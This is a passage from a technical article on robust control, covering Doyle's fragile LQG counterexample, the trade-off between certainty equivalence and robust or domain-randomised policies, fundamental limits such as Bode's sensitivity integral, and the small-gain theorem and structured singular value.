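With $q = \sigma = 1$, both gains are about 4.24 and $m$ must lie between 0.875 and 1.056. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.92. With $q = \sigma = 1{,}000$, both gains are about 33.7, which lowers the upper limit to 1.0009, so an actuator that is 0.09% too strong makes the system unstable.

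Just past the limit, the controller fails slowly. With an actuator 0.1% too strong, a deviation takes more than 300 units of time to double, so a short test might miss the problem. With an actuator 10% too strong, it doubles in about three units. In both cases the long-run cost is infinite. A controller designed for the true actuator would have a finite cost, so the shortfall and the regret are infinite too.

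A designer cannot see this from the modelled performance. Lee and colleagues study a discrete-time version in which the penalty on effort and the sensor noise shrink together. As they shrink, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but the cost's sensitivity to an error in the actuator's strength grows without limit.

### Why the estimator destroys the margin

The Kalman filter predicts the effect of each action using the modelled strength of the actuator. Write $e = x - \hat x$ for the error in the estimate. In general notation, with $L$ for the filter gain, subtracting the filter's equation from the true dynamics gives

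$$\dot e = (A - LC)\,e + (m-1)\,B u + \text{noise}.$$

If the model is right, $m = 1$ and the action drops out of the equation for the estimation error. The error then dies away whatever the controller does, which is why engineers can design the filter and the controller separately. If $m$ differs from 1, every action adds to the estimation error, and the error changes the next action. This feedback path does not exist in the model. Its strength depends on both gains, which is why the product $df$ appears in Doyle's conditions. An LQR controller has no such path because it reads the state directly.

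The gains $f$ and $d$ grow with $q$ and $\sigma$, so the example becomes more fragile if the designer demands tighter control or assumes larger disturbances. Doyle noted that engineers often did both to make their designs less sensitive.

This fragility doesn't depend on how the designer finds the policy. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points to search for a good policy on a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. The best policy performed about 8% worse than the optimum and kept the system stable only while the actuator's strength stayed between 0.963 and 1.011 times its nominal value. More process noise in training reduced these margins, so it is a poor substitute for errors inside the control loop. Randomly varying the strength of the actions in training increased the margins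 but worsened performance somewhat.

### Whether the example is typical

Doyle's result means that no single margin holds for every LQG problem, but it doesn't imply that every LQG controller is fragile. He concluded that LQG designers must test the margins of each design, as engineers had always done with older methods. Mania and colleagues prove that an LQG controller designed from an estimated model stabilises the real system if the estimation error is below a threshold that depends on the system.

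The Norwegian control engineer Sigurd Skogestad has since recalculated the example in an open letter to Doyle. He observes that model predictive control, which he calls LQG in new packaging, is now used almost everywhere, yet people rarely mention small margins. He suggests that the problem may be rare when engineers choose reasonable weights. The most unusual feature of Doyle's example is that one disturbance affects both states at once, so Skogestad also tried a disturbance that enters only at the actuator. The table gives his results for $q = 1$ and for a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

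| Controller | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin | Delay tolerated (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.47 | no limit | 61.8° | 0.27 |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° | 0.13 |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° | 0.25 |
| LQG, disturbance at actuator, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9.2° | 0.13 |
| LQG, disturbance at actuator, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51.1° | 0.25 |
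| LQG, disturbance at actuator, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61.4° | 0.27 |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 46.1° | 0.08 |

Doyle's version has poor margins for any choice of weights. Even as $q$ and $\sigma$ approach zero, the highest stable gain is only 1.0625. With the more conventional disturbance, the margins are almost as poor at $\sigma = 1$, but a very large $\sigma$ restores nearly all of LQR's margins. A single margin can also mislead, since the PID controller tolerates any increase in gain but less delay than any other controller in the table.

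Such fragility can also occur in systems that are stable without control, as Doyle's paper says and Skogestad questioned. Lee and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a stable variant of the example. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the optimal controller for a simplified flexible aircraft, and its guaranteed tolerance for combined gain and phase errors was less than 1%. Lee and colleagues call their main example contrived, but add that similar problems arise in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of actions and weakly to others.

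Optimal controllers can also be fragile outside textbook examples. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO uses more than 300 controllers to hold its optics in place, and each adds some noise to the measurements. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated LQG controllers for one of the mirror alignment loops, using noise measured at the Hanford site. All of them had phase margins below 10°, while the usual minimum is 30°. They would be unusable because the instrument drifts by more than they could tolerate. The weights came from the detector's scientific goals and were not chosen to produce a fragile design. None of this shows how common such fragility is.

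### Fictitious noise and loop transfer recovery

At the end of his paper, Doyle suggested a remedy, which is to design the filter for noise that does not exist. The location of this noise matters, since more noise made his example worse. Fictitious noise at the actuator represents uncertainty about what the actions do, so the resulting filter relies less on its prediction of their effects and more on the measurements.

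Adding fictitious noise worsens the filter's modelled performance, because if the real disturbance has $\sigma = 1$, the filter designed for $\sigma = 1$ is optimal. In Skogestad's version with the disturbance at the actuator, the optimal controller has a modelled cost of about 427. Designing the filter for $\sigma = 100$ widens the stable range of actuator gains from 0.91–1.08 to 0.77–1.35, but raises the cost to about 985. The filter for $\sigma = 10^6$ tolerates a sixfold gain, but its cost is more than 500 times the optimum because it reacts so strongly to measurement noise. Fully recovering LQR's margins would make little sense here, but giving up a little modelled performance might. A filter for $\sigma = 10$ raises the cost by about 19% over the optimum and roughly doubles the tolerance for an actuator stronger than modelled, from 8% to 16%.

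Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, developed the idea into what engineers now call *loop transfer recovery*. As the fictitious noise increases, the loop gain approaches that of the LQR controller, and the LQR margins return. *Nonlinear Feedback Linearization and LQG/LTR Control* (2025) applies the method to a generator connected to a power grid. The paper uses a noise setting of about 9 to balance noise rejection and robustness, and finds that a setting of 100 makes the closed loop unstable. The procedure still interests practitioners, and Aalen University (2025) announced a new guide for them, *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025).

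Full recovery generally requires a *minimum-phase* system. A system that is not minimum-phase often starts by moving away from the point where it will finally settle. Lee and colleagues note that some of these systems are not robust under any controller, so no choice of fictitious noise can help.

### H-infinity control

Loop transfer recovery keeps the LQG objective and distorts the noise model. *H-infinity control* changes the objective. Let $P(\omega)$ describe how strongly the controlled system amplifies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. With one disturbance and one output, LQG minimises the *H2 norm*, while H-infinity control minimises the *H-infinity norm*:

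$$\|P\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\pi}\int |P(\omega)|^2\, d\omega}, \qquad \|P\|_\infty = \max_\omega |P(\omega)|.$$

The H2 norm combines all frequencies, so LQG design can allow a high, narrow peak in exchange for a small improvement at other frequencies. The H-infinity norm, which George Zames introduced to control theory in 1981, is the height of the highest peak. It measures the damage from the worst possible disturbance of a given energy, so the designer does not need to know how likely each disturbance is. One version of the theory grew out of a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the disturbance. Safonov and Fan trace this game to work by Mageirou and Ho in 1977.

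A low peak protects against model error if the designer applies the norm to the right quantity. Suppose the true loop gain is $(1+\delta)\,\ell(\omega)$, where the relative error $\delta$ can be a complex number that changes with frequency. The loop reaches the edge of instability when $(1+\delta)\,\ell(\omega) = -1$. Rearranging gives

$$T(\omega) = \frac{\ell(\omega)}{1+\ell(\omega)} = -\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

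If $|T(\omega)|$ never exceeds $M$, no relative error smaller than $1/M$ can destabilise the loop, a result that MIT also derives. In Doyle's example, $|T|$ at zero frequency equals $df$. That is about 1,135 when $q = \sigma = 1{,}000$, and 1/1,135 is the 0.09% error that destabilises the system. (Errors in several channels at once call for a more refined measure than this one peak.)

MacMillan and McCuller point out that switching LIGO's noise problem from the H2 to the H-infinity norm would not, on its own, improve robustness or reduce the noise that matters to astronomers. The pure H-infinity solution leaves no freedom to minimise average noise. They therefore used the H-infinity norm as a constraint, and searched for the controller with the least noise among those that kept the peak of $|T|$ below a chosen limit. A limit of about 1.27 gives a phase margin of roughly 45°.

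Tightening the limit increased the noise, but the calculated controllers still did better than LIGO's hand-tuned one at the same phase margin. They could cut the loss of observatory range caused by this loop's noise by a factor of ten, and the mirror's residual motion by a factor of about four. These results come from a model fitted to measurements, and MacMillan and McCuller did not run the controllers on the detector. The results suggest that a designer can give up some modelled performance for robustness and still improve on a hand-tuned controller.

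### Does optimal control give false confidence?

In his March 2026 post *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht draws a harsher lesson. He accepts that optimal control is useful for design, since adjusting the two penalties $Q$ and $R$ is easier than tuning dozens of unrelated controller settings. But he calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because they vanish once the controller must rely on noisy measurements. That leaves LQR as the only optimal control problem of reasonable complexity that is both solvable and robust, which he considers a strange foundation for an engineering philosophy. In his view, optimal control offers "a false sense of interpretability and rigor", and real robustness comes from expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

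Recht writes that measurement uncertainty makes the LQG policy exceptionally fragile, but Doyle proved only that it can. Skogestad's table includes LQG controllers that use estimators and still have large margins, and Recht's own paper with Mania and Tu shows that the tolerance depends on the system. Mathematics also exposed the problem. Anyone with an LQG design can calculate its margins in minutes, before building anything. The false confidence comes from treating a proof of optimality in the model as a proof about the real system, and calculating the margins is a direct way to avoid that mistake.

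Recht's complaint still has some merit. A designer who raises $\sigma$ to $10^6$ because the margins look better is using it as a tuning parameter rather than a description of the disturbance, so the resulting controller is optimal for a problem other than the real one. This is close to Recht's idea of scaffolding, and it leaves the important decision to the engineer's judgment. Robust control makes that decision more explicit, but Recht objects that it is difficult, has its own computational demands and rarely appears in university courses.

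Recht's argument is strongest for learned policies in complicated environments, where no formula gives the margins. In a later post, he warns against hoping that a robustness problem in simple linear systems will disappear in hard nonlinear ones. The designer of such an agent can still look for its margins in a simulator by strengthening and weakening its actions and delaying its observations until it fails. The runs need to be long, because in Doyle's example, just past the limit, a deviation took hundreds of time units to double.

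## Deciding between better data, a redesigned system and a robust policy

A designer who finds that the optimal policy is fragile can collect more data, redesign the system so that model errors matter less, or choose a *robust policy*. A robust policy performs acceptably across an *uncertainty set*, the models that the designer wants it to handle, but performs worse than the optimal policy under the original model. It needs no new experiments or hardware. The argument against using one routinely is that when the model is reasonably accurate, certainty equivalence (acting as if the model were exact) loses almost no performance, so the robust policy sacrifices performance for protection that the system doesn't need.

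### Why small model errors cost so little

Mania and colleagues proved that, for both LQR and LQG, the regret of certainty equivalence grows with the square of the model error when that error is small. Halving the error therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter. Estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ experiments, so the regret shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

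The reason is that any smooth cost curve is flat at its minimum. Take a system with one state, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$, where the noise has variance 1 and the policy is $u_t = -k x_t$. Let $k^\star$ be the optimal gain and $P$ the optimal long-run cost. The exact formula that Mania and colleagues use then reduces to

$$\text{regret}(k) = \frac{(R + b^2 P)\,(k - k^\star)^2}{1 - (a - bk)^2}.$$

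A small error in $a$ or $b$ shifts the gain by a roughly proportional amount, and the formula squares that shift. The denominator, which comes from the long-run variance of the state, shrinks to zero as $|a - bk|$ approaches 1, the edge of instability. The formula holds only if the controller stabilises the true system ($|a - bk| < 1$), and otherwise the cost is infinite.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows both the flat region and its edge. The true system has $a = 1.05$ and $b = 1$, so a deviation grows by 5% per step without control. The cost function weights control effort far more heavily than deviation, with $Q = 1$ and $R = 1{,}000$. The optimal gain is 0.106 and the optimal cost is 112. The table shows the results when the designer knows $b$ but underestimates $a$.

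| Estimate of $a$ | Error | Certainty equivalent gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.045 | 0.005 | 0.097 | 0.9 |
| 1.04 | 0.01 | 0.089 | 4.4 |
| 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.072 | 30 |
| 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.056 | 217 |
| 1.01 | 0.04 | 0.042 | infinite |

An error of 0.005 in the estimate worsens performance by less than 1% relative to the optimum. With the estimate of 1.01, the designer expects each deviation to shrink to 0.9675 times its size at each step. In the real system it grows to 1.0075 times its size, because the gain of 0.0425 does not offset the 5% growth. The deviation grows slowly, taking about 92 steps to double.

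The direction of the error also matters. Overestimating $a$ by 0.04 makes the controller act more strongly than necessary but gives a regret of only 24, so stronger control is the cautious choice in this system too.

Mania and colleagues' guarantee covers a smaller range of errors when the optimally controlled system is slow to damp deviations. No single threshold works for every system, because if an actuator has almost no effect, a tiny error can determine whether control is possible. An earlier robust method by Dean and colleagues tolerates larger errors, but its guaranteed regret is proportional to the error, not to the square of the error as in Mania and colleagues' guarantee. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate, which matches Dean and colleagues' experiments.

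### Certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomisation

Fujinami and colleagues compared certainty equivalence with two other ways of designing an LQR controller from the same data. All three begin by fitting the model with least squares.

- *Robust control* draws a confidence region around the fitted model, large enough to contain the true system with high probability, and minimises the largest regret over that region. (The more usual version minimises the largest cost.)
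- *Domain randomisation* chooses the controller with the best average cost over models sampled from a distribution. Fujinami and colleagues sampled uniformly from the same confidence region. Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation to train a policy in many versions of a simulator.

The one-state example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the estimate is 1.01 and the uncertainty set runs from 0.96 to 1.06.

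| Design | Gain | Cost if $a = 1.01$ | Cost if $a = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | 44 | infinite |
| Domain randomisation, 0.96 to 1.06 | 0.082 | 56 | 123 |
| Robust control, 0.96 to 1.06 | 0.088 | 58 | 117 |
| Robust control, 0.3 to 1.8 | 0.925 | 863 | 871 |

With the narrow set, robust control stabilises the true system at a cost only 4% above the optimum of 112. If the estimate was right, the cost is about a third higher than necessary. Fujinami and colleagues use the wide set, 0.3 to 1.8, to show how much uncertainty a robust controller can handle here. The controller designed for this set also stabilises the true system by acting more strongly, but its cost is nearly eight times the optimum. Much of the extra cost of robust control therefore comes from the size of the uncertainty set.

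#### What the theory guarantees

For each method, Fujinami and colleagues give an upper bound on the regret that holds after enough experiments. Two matrices determine its main term. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly regret rises with an error in each parameter or combination of parameters. The *Fisher information*, $F_I$, measures how much one experiment reveals about each of them. The product $H F_I^{-1}$ is large where the controller is sensitive to a parameter or combination that the data barely reveal. With $d$ unknown parameters, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constant factors.

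| Method | Main term of the regret bound | Burn-in: experiments needed before the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H F_I^{-1})$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ |
| Robust control | $\frac{1}{N}\,d\,\lVert H F_I^{-1}\rVert$ | the larger of $\lVert P\rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$ |
| Domain randomisation | $\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H F_I^{-1})$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{11}\max(\lVert B\rVert, 1)^{16}$ |

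The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the contributions of all the parameters. The robust bound counts every parameter as if it were as harmful as the worst one. If one of 18 parameters accounts for nearly all the sensitivity, the robust bound is about 18 times as large. In earlier analyses, the regret of robust control shrank only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Fujinami and colleagues improved this to $1/N$, so the remaining disadvantage is a constant factor. They suspect that this disadvantage is real, but have not proved that robust control must do worse.

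Robust control has shorter burn-in times than certainty equivalence. $P$ is the matrix version of the optimal cost and is large for systems that are hard to control. $r$ measures how far the model can move before no single certainty equivalent controller works for all the models in the range. In the one-state example, $P$ is 112 and $r$ is at least 0.75, so the burn-in term is about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for certainty equivalence and $1.6 \times 10^{8}$ for robust control.

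These are very loose sufficient conditions, so they shouldn't be read as realistic experiment counts. A general theorem that Fujinami and colleagues cite covers this system only for errors up to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, while certainty equivalence actually tolerates an underestimate of about 0.034. This gap is a reason to test a particular controller directly instead of relying on the general threshold.

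#### What the experiments found

Fujinami and colleagues compared certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomisation on a slightly unstable system with three states and three actions, using 500 random seeds and varying amounts of data. Robust control and domain randomisation both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. As data accumulated, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually improved as fast as certainty equivalence.

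Fujinami and colleagues also ran an experiment on a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity, using 100 seeds and a controller that replanned at every step. The domain-randomised version averaged its plans over 15 sampled pendulums. It beat certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and the two then improved at the same rate as data increased. They did not test robust control on the pendulum, because it is hard to compute for nonlinear systems.

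Domain randomisation looks like the best compromise in these results, but its advantage with little data is unproven. Its proven burn-in is longer than that of certainty equivalence. The advantage is hard to prove because a controller with a low average cost can still have very high costs near the true system. Fujinami and colleagues also had no guarantee that their algorithm would find the best average controller. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent finds it if the sampled systems are similar enough. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives another algorithm and analyses when it preserves stability.

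Increasing a setting that sounds cautious, such as a regularisation penalty, does not necessarily make a controller more reliable. *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) compares its new controllers with another method that designs directly from data, with an adjustable penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, the other method failed to stabilise the system in 22% of trials and performed about as well as the new controllers in the rest. With a penalty of 2, it failed in every trial. The new controllers, which have an explicit stability guarantee, stabilised the system in every trial.

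### When the true system is outside the model class

All the results for certainty equivalence assume that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real system exactly. Fujinami and colleagues fit a linear model to data from a linear system, so the only error is statistical and more data will remove it. They point out that roboticists value domain randomisation partly because it seems to cope with simulators whose structure is wrong, a case their analysis does not cover.

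Lee and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2026 paper on the fragility of learning LQG controllers. They study a discrete-time relative of Doyle's counterexample in which the actuator affects two states. The learner fixes one of the two effects at $1 + \varepsilon$, when it is really 1, and estimates the other from data. With unlimited data, that estimate becomes exact, but the regret still levels off at a value proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$.

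The regret is still quadratic in the error, so a small structural error is harmless if $H$ is moderate, but in a fragile system $H$ can be enormous. A confidence region computed from the data does not reveal the structural error, because it shrinks around the wrong model. A robust policy designed for that region also becomes less cautious as data accumulate, and can end up as fragile as the certainty equivalent one. The case for certainty equivalence is therefore strongest when the designer trusts the form of the model and is unsure only of its parameter values.

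### Limits that no policy can escape

Some systems tolerate little model error under any policy. For these, a robust policy is as inadequate a remedy as more data.

The oldest such limit concerns the *sensitivity*, $S(\omega) = 1/(1+\ell(\omega))$, where $\ell(\omega)$ is the loop gain at frequency $\omega$. Its size is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. Below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it amplifies it. A high peak also means that the loop gain passes close to the critical point $-1$, so a small model error can cause instability. *Bode's sensitivity integral* states that

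$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_i p_i,$$

where the $p_i$ are the growth rates of the system's unstable motions. If there are none, the integral is zero, and any suppression at one frequency requires an equal amount of amplification elsewhere. If there are some, amplification must exceed suppression.

The ideal LQR controller is exempt from this law only because it responds instantly at every frequency. It satisfies $|1+\ell(\omega)| \ge 1$, so it never amplifies anything. The integral applies to systems and controllers with finite bandwidth, which includes all real ones.

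Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, an article based on a lecture he gave in 1989, calls the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer can move it from one frequency to another but cannot remove it. Stein points out that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency $\Omega$, the *available bandwidth*, so the designer has to keep the dirt below $\Omega$ and cannot spread it harmlessly thin over higher frequencies. If the dirt is spread evenly, the sensitivity is $e^{\pi p/\Omega}$ at every frequency up to $\Omega$, and lowering it at some of those frequencies raises the peak.

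Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was deliberately unstable. In some flight conditions, deviations grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds. Airframe bending and flight computer speed limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Given the required performance, the sensitivity had to reach at least 1.75 at some frequency. A realisable version of this best case had a phase margin of 35°, but military specifications required 45°.

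Several teams tried to design a controller with modern optimisation tools, but none found an acceptable one. According to Stein, the tools kept them from seeing the limit until late in the project. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Stein suggests that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

Actuators also have limited strength, so a policy can stabilize an unstable system only near its target. In the one-state example, a deviation grows by 5% per step, so if the action cannot exceed 1 unit, no policy can correct a deviation larger than 20. Stein cites media reports that limits on how fast the control surfaces could move contributed to the crash of a prototype Gripen fighter in 1989.

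#### Balancing a stick

In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016), the latter of whom wrote the LQG counterexample, explain similar limits with an experiment anyone can try. A person balancing a stick on one hand reacts to its movement after a delay $\tau$ of about 0.3 seconds. In that time a deviation grows by a factor of $e^{p\tau}$, where $p$ is the growth rate. Shorter sticks fall faster, so their $p$ is larger.

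Where the person looks also matters. If they look at a low point with the rest of the stick out of view, the stick can swing in a way that leaves that point still. Engineers call this an *unstable zero*, and $q$ is the rate of the hidden motion. Leong and Doyle prove that for every stabilising controller

$$\max_\omega |T(\omega)| \;\ge\; \left|\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right| e^{p\tau},$$

where $T$ is the quantity from the previous section whose peak determines how much relative error the loop can tolerate. Without an unstable zero, the fraction drops out. The following values use Leong and Doyle's formula with their figures of 3.25 kg for the arm and 0.1 kg for the stick. (The lengths are effective lengths, which are two-thirds of the stick's actual length.)

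| Stick | Delay | Where the person looks | Smallest possible peak of $\lvert T\rvert$ | Largest error that any controller can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.2 s | top | 1.9 | 53% |
| 1 m | 0.3 s | top | 2.6 | 39% |
| 1 m | 0.5 s | top | 4.9 | 20% |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 s | top | 3.9 | 26% |
| 1 m | 0.3 s | halfway up | 15.8 | 6% |

Balancing a long stick while looking halfway up it is far harder than balancing a stick half as long. Leong and Doyle report that this agrees qualitatively with what people experience. Practice in choosing movements cannot recover the lost tolerance, but looking at the top of the stick recovers it immediately. Likewise, an engineer may gain more by moving a sensor or shortening a delay than by any change of policy.

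### How much data a fragile system needs

Fragile systems are also hard to learn to control. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret that applies to any method of turning recorded data into a stabilising linear controller. With enough data, and for the worst system in a small neighbourhood of the one under study, the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H F_I^{-1}).$$

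The quantities needed are again the sensitivity $H$ and the Fisher information $F_I$, this time for a controller that sees only noisy measurements. Without the neighbourhood, a method that ignores the data could trivially come out best by happening to output the right controller.

Three of their examples become arbitrarily hard as one known setting changes:

- In the discrete-time version of Doyle's counterexample from the previous section, where the penalty on effort and the sensor noise both equal $\sigma$, $H$ grows as $2{,}048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$ when $\sigma$ shrinks, while the information per experiment approaches a constant. Cutting $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 therefore requires about 1,000 times as much data for the same regret.
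- In a system with an unstable zero at a distance $\xi$ from its poles, data become more informative as $\xi$ shrinks, but sensitivity grows faster. Even relative to the optimal cost, which also grows, the regret is proportional to $1/(\xi N)$.
- In a system whose sensor mixes two states, the setting $s$ determines how strongly the second state affects the measurement. For large $s$, $H$ is about $86s$ and the information about $18.6/s^2$, so doubling $s$ requires eight times as much data. The optimal cost stays near 28 and gives no hint of the problem. Adding strong random probing to the actions raised the information almost a thousandfold, but doubling $s$ still required eight times as much data.

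The problem remains even when the controller sees the whole state. Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023) derived a similar bound for that case in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*. This bound increases with the optimal cost, so systems that are hard to control tend to be hard to learn to control. For some classes of system, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

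These results support certainty equivalence. Lee and colleagues show that with ample data its regret approaches $\frac{1}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H F_I^{-1})$, which is within a factor of two of the lower bound. When certainty equivalence needs an impractical amount of data to reach low regret, so does every other method. A controller designed with fictitious noise does not converge to the optimum as data accumulate. The bound does not rule out caution when data are scarce. Lee and colleagues note that a fixed robust controller that ignores the data can keep its regret bounded throughout a small neighbourhood, and that learning overtakes it only after a burn-in period.

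The designer can still change $H$ and $F_I$. Better experiments provide more information about the parameters the controller is sensitive to. Just recording a good policy at work may not, because under some policies two different models predict exactly the same data. Random probing makes it possible to tell such models apart.

Changing the sensor affects both matrices. In a variant of the sensor example with different noise, Lee and colleagues varied $s$ between 0 and 3. A larger $s$ lowered the optimal cost and made the controller less sensitive, but it also made the unknown parameter harder to estimate. The best value of $s$ therefore rose with the amount of data, so a team that can run only a few experiments should build a sensor with a smaller $s$ than a team that can run many. The calculation requires the value of the unknown parameter, so Lee and colleagues suggest using its worst plausible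 value.

### A decision procedure

**Designers should check the physical limits before choosing a policy.** This means estimating the fastest growth rate, the total delay and the available bandwidth, and looking for motions that the sensors cannot detect. If the smallest possible peak of $|S|$ or $|T|$ implies too little tolerance, a better policy will not help, and the system needs to be redesigned by, for example, moving a sensor, shortening a delay or slowing the unstable motion. If redesign is impossible, the designers must either accept a lower margin, as the X-29 programme did, or not operate the system.

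A designer can test the certainty equivalent policy on the models that the data cannot rule out by sampling many of them from the confidence region, running the policy in each and recording the regret. The test should also include a few models with a different structure, since the confidence region cannot represent structural errors. If the policy is stable in all of these models and its largest regret is acceptable, the designer can use it. If it fails in some, the choice between better data, a redesigned system and a robust policy depends on how much data the designer has and whether a failure can be undone.

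| | Failure can be undone | Failure cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Little data, more available** | Run a domain-randomised or robust policy while collecting more, then repeat the test | Collect data under a robust policy or in a safe replica before full use |
| **Little data, no more available** | Use domain randomisation, monitor it and keep a fallback ready | Use a robust policy, or redesign the system if the policy costs too much |
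| **Plenty of data** | Suspect the model's structure, try certainty equivalence under supervision and correct the model | Redesign if possible, and otherwise use a robust policy that allows for structural errors |

Whether someone can undo a failure depends partly on how fast it develops. An operator has time to intervene when a deviation doubles every 92 steps, but no pilot can take over when it doubles in 0.12 seconds. Collecting data from an unstable system also requires a policy that keeps it stable, so the designer may need a robust policy at the start even if they plan to replace it.

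When failures cannot be undone, one of the methods by Dean and colleagues offers a useful compromise between full robustness and certainty equivalence. It requires the controller to stabilise every model in the uncertainty set, but otherwise optimises it for the nominal model. Mania and colleagues explain why this method did well in experiments with small errors. Once the set is small enough, the certainty equivalent controller already meets the requirement, so the method selects that controller and no performance is lost to robustness.

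In the one-state example, with an estimate of 1.01 and an uncertainty of ±0.05, certainty equivalence fails the test because it is unstable for any true value above about 1.042. If the uncertainty were ±0.01, it would pass, with a regret of less than 5 across the whole range. Reducing the uncertainty that far takes about 25 times as much data. The alternative is the robust controller, whose control cost is a third higher than necessary if the estimate is right. A company that can run cheap experiments overnight should probably collect the data. If each experiment wears out an expensive machine, the robust controller may be the better choice.

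## Stating which model errors to guard against

In the one-state example, the robust controllers allowed for only one kind of error, a wrong value of $a$, which sets how fast deviations grow. Widening the set of allowed values from between 0.96 and 1.06 to between 0.3 and 1.8 made the controller look far more cautious but reduced its tolerance for an error the set left out, an actuator stronger than modelled. When $a$ is 1.05, the narrow-set controller keeps the system stable until the actuator is about 23 times as strong as modelled, while the wide-set controller fails at 2.2 times.

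A designer therefore has to decide which model errors to include and how they can combine. The choice depends partly on facts about the system and partly on computation, since some realistic sets of errors are too hard to plan with.

### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers usually draw the true system as the nominal model with an extra block, $\Delta$, that stands for whatever the model gets wrong. A signal enters $\Delta$, comes out altered, travels round the rest of the loop and enters $\Delta$ again. Let $M$ describe the rest of the loop as $\Delta$ meets it, and let $\bar\sigma$ be the *largest singular value*, the most by which a matrix can magnify any input. The *small-gain theorem* states that if $M$ and $\Delta$ are each stable, the whole loop is stable whenever

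$$\bar\sigma(M(\omega))\;\bar\sigma(\Delta(\omega)) < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega.$$

Under this condition a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop and dies out. For a single channel, the theorem gives the rule from Doyle's example that no relative error smaller than one over the peak of $|T|$ can destabilise the loop.

The theorem needs only a limit on the error's size, which is often all a designer knows about it. The MIT lecture *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the example of a magnetic levitation rig whose physical constants nobody knows accurately. Working out the exact range of the error at each frequency is difficult, so engineers usually assume one simple set of possible errors for all frequencies.

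The lecture also shows that the classical margins are uncertainty sets. A gain margin covers an interval of real values of the relative error $\delta$, a phase margin covers an arc of a circle in the complex plane, and the small-gain theorem covers a whole disc. A controller with good gain and phase margins can still become unstable if the actuator is slightly stronger than modeled and also slightly delayed, because that combination lies on neither the interval nor the arc.

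The disc may include errors that cannot happen. If a system has two actuators, each with its own error and no influence on the other, $\Delta$ is diagonal. For errors with this kind of block structure, course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the small-gain condition as "far from necessary".

### The structured singular value

Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, shows how large the difference can be. His example is a two-channel version of $T$ whose eigenvalues are ½ and whose largest singular value is about 250. One matrix that fits is

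$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 250 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. The two singular values have a product equal to the determinant, 0.25, and their squares add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, 62,500.5, so they are about 250 and 0.001.

The loop reaches the edge of instability when the determinant of $I + \Delta T$ is zero. If both channels have the same gain error $\delta$, the determinant is $(1 + 0.5\delta)^2$, which is zero only at $\delta = -2$. Now suppose instead that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the signal in channel 1 leaks into channel 2:

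$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ \varepsilon & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(I + \Delta T) = 1 + 250\,\varepsilon.$$

This is zero at $\varepsilon = -0.004$. The nominal loop amplifies a signal 250 times from channel 2 to channel 1, which is harmless as long as none of it returns to channel 2, but a leak of 0.4% is enough to complete a feedback path between the channels.

John Doyle's *structured singular value*, written $\mu$, is one over the size of the smallest destabilising error that has the structure the designer considers possible:

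| Errors that the designer considers possible | Smallest destabilising error | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain error in both channels | 2 | 0.5 |
| A separate gain error in each channel | 2 | 0.5 |
| Any error, including leaks between channels | 0.004 | 250 |

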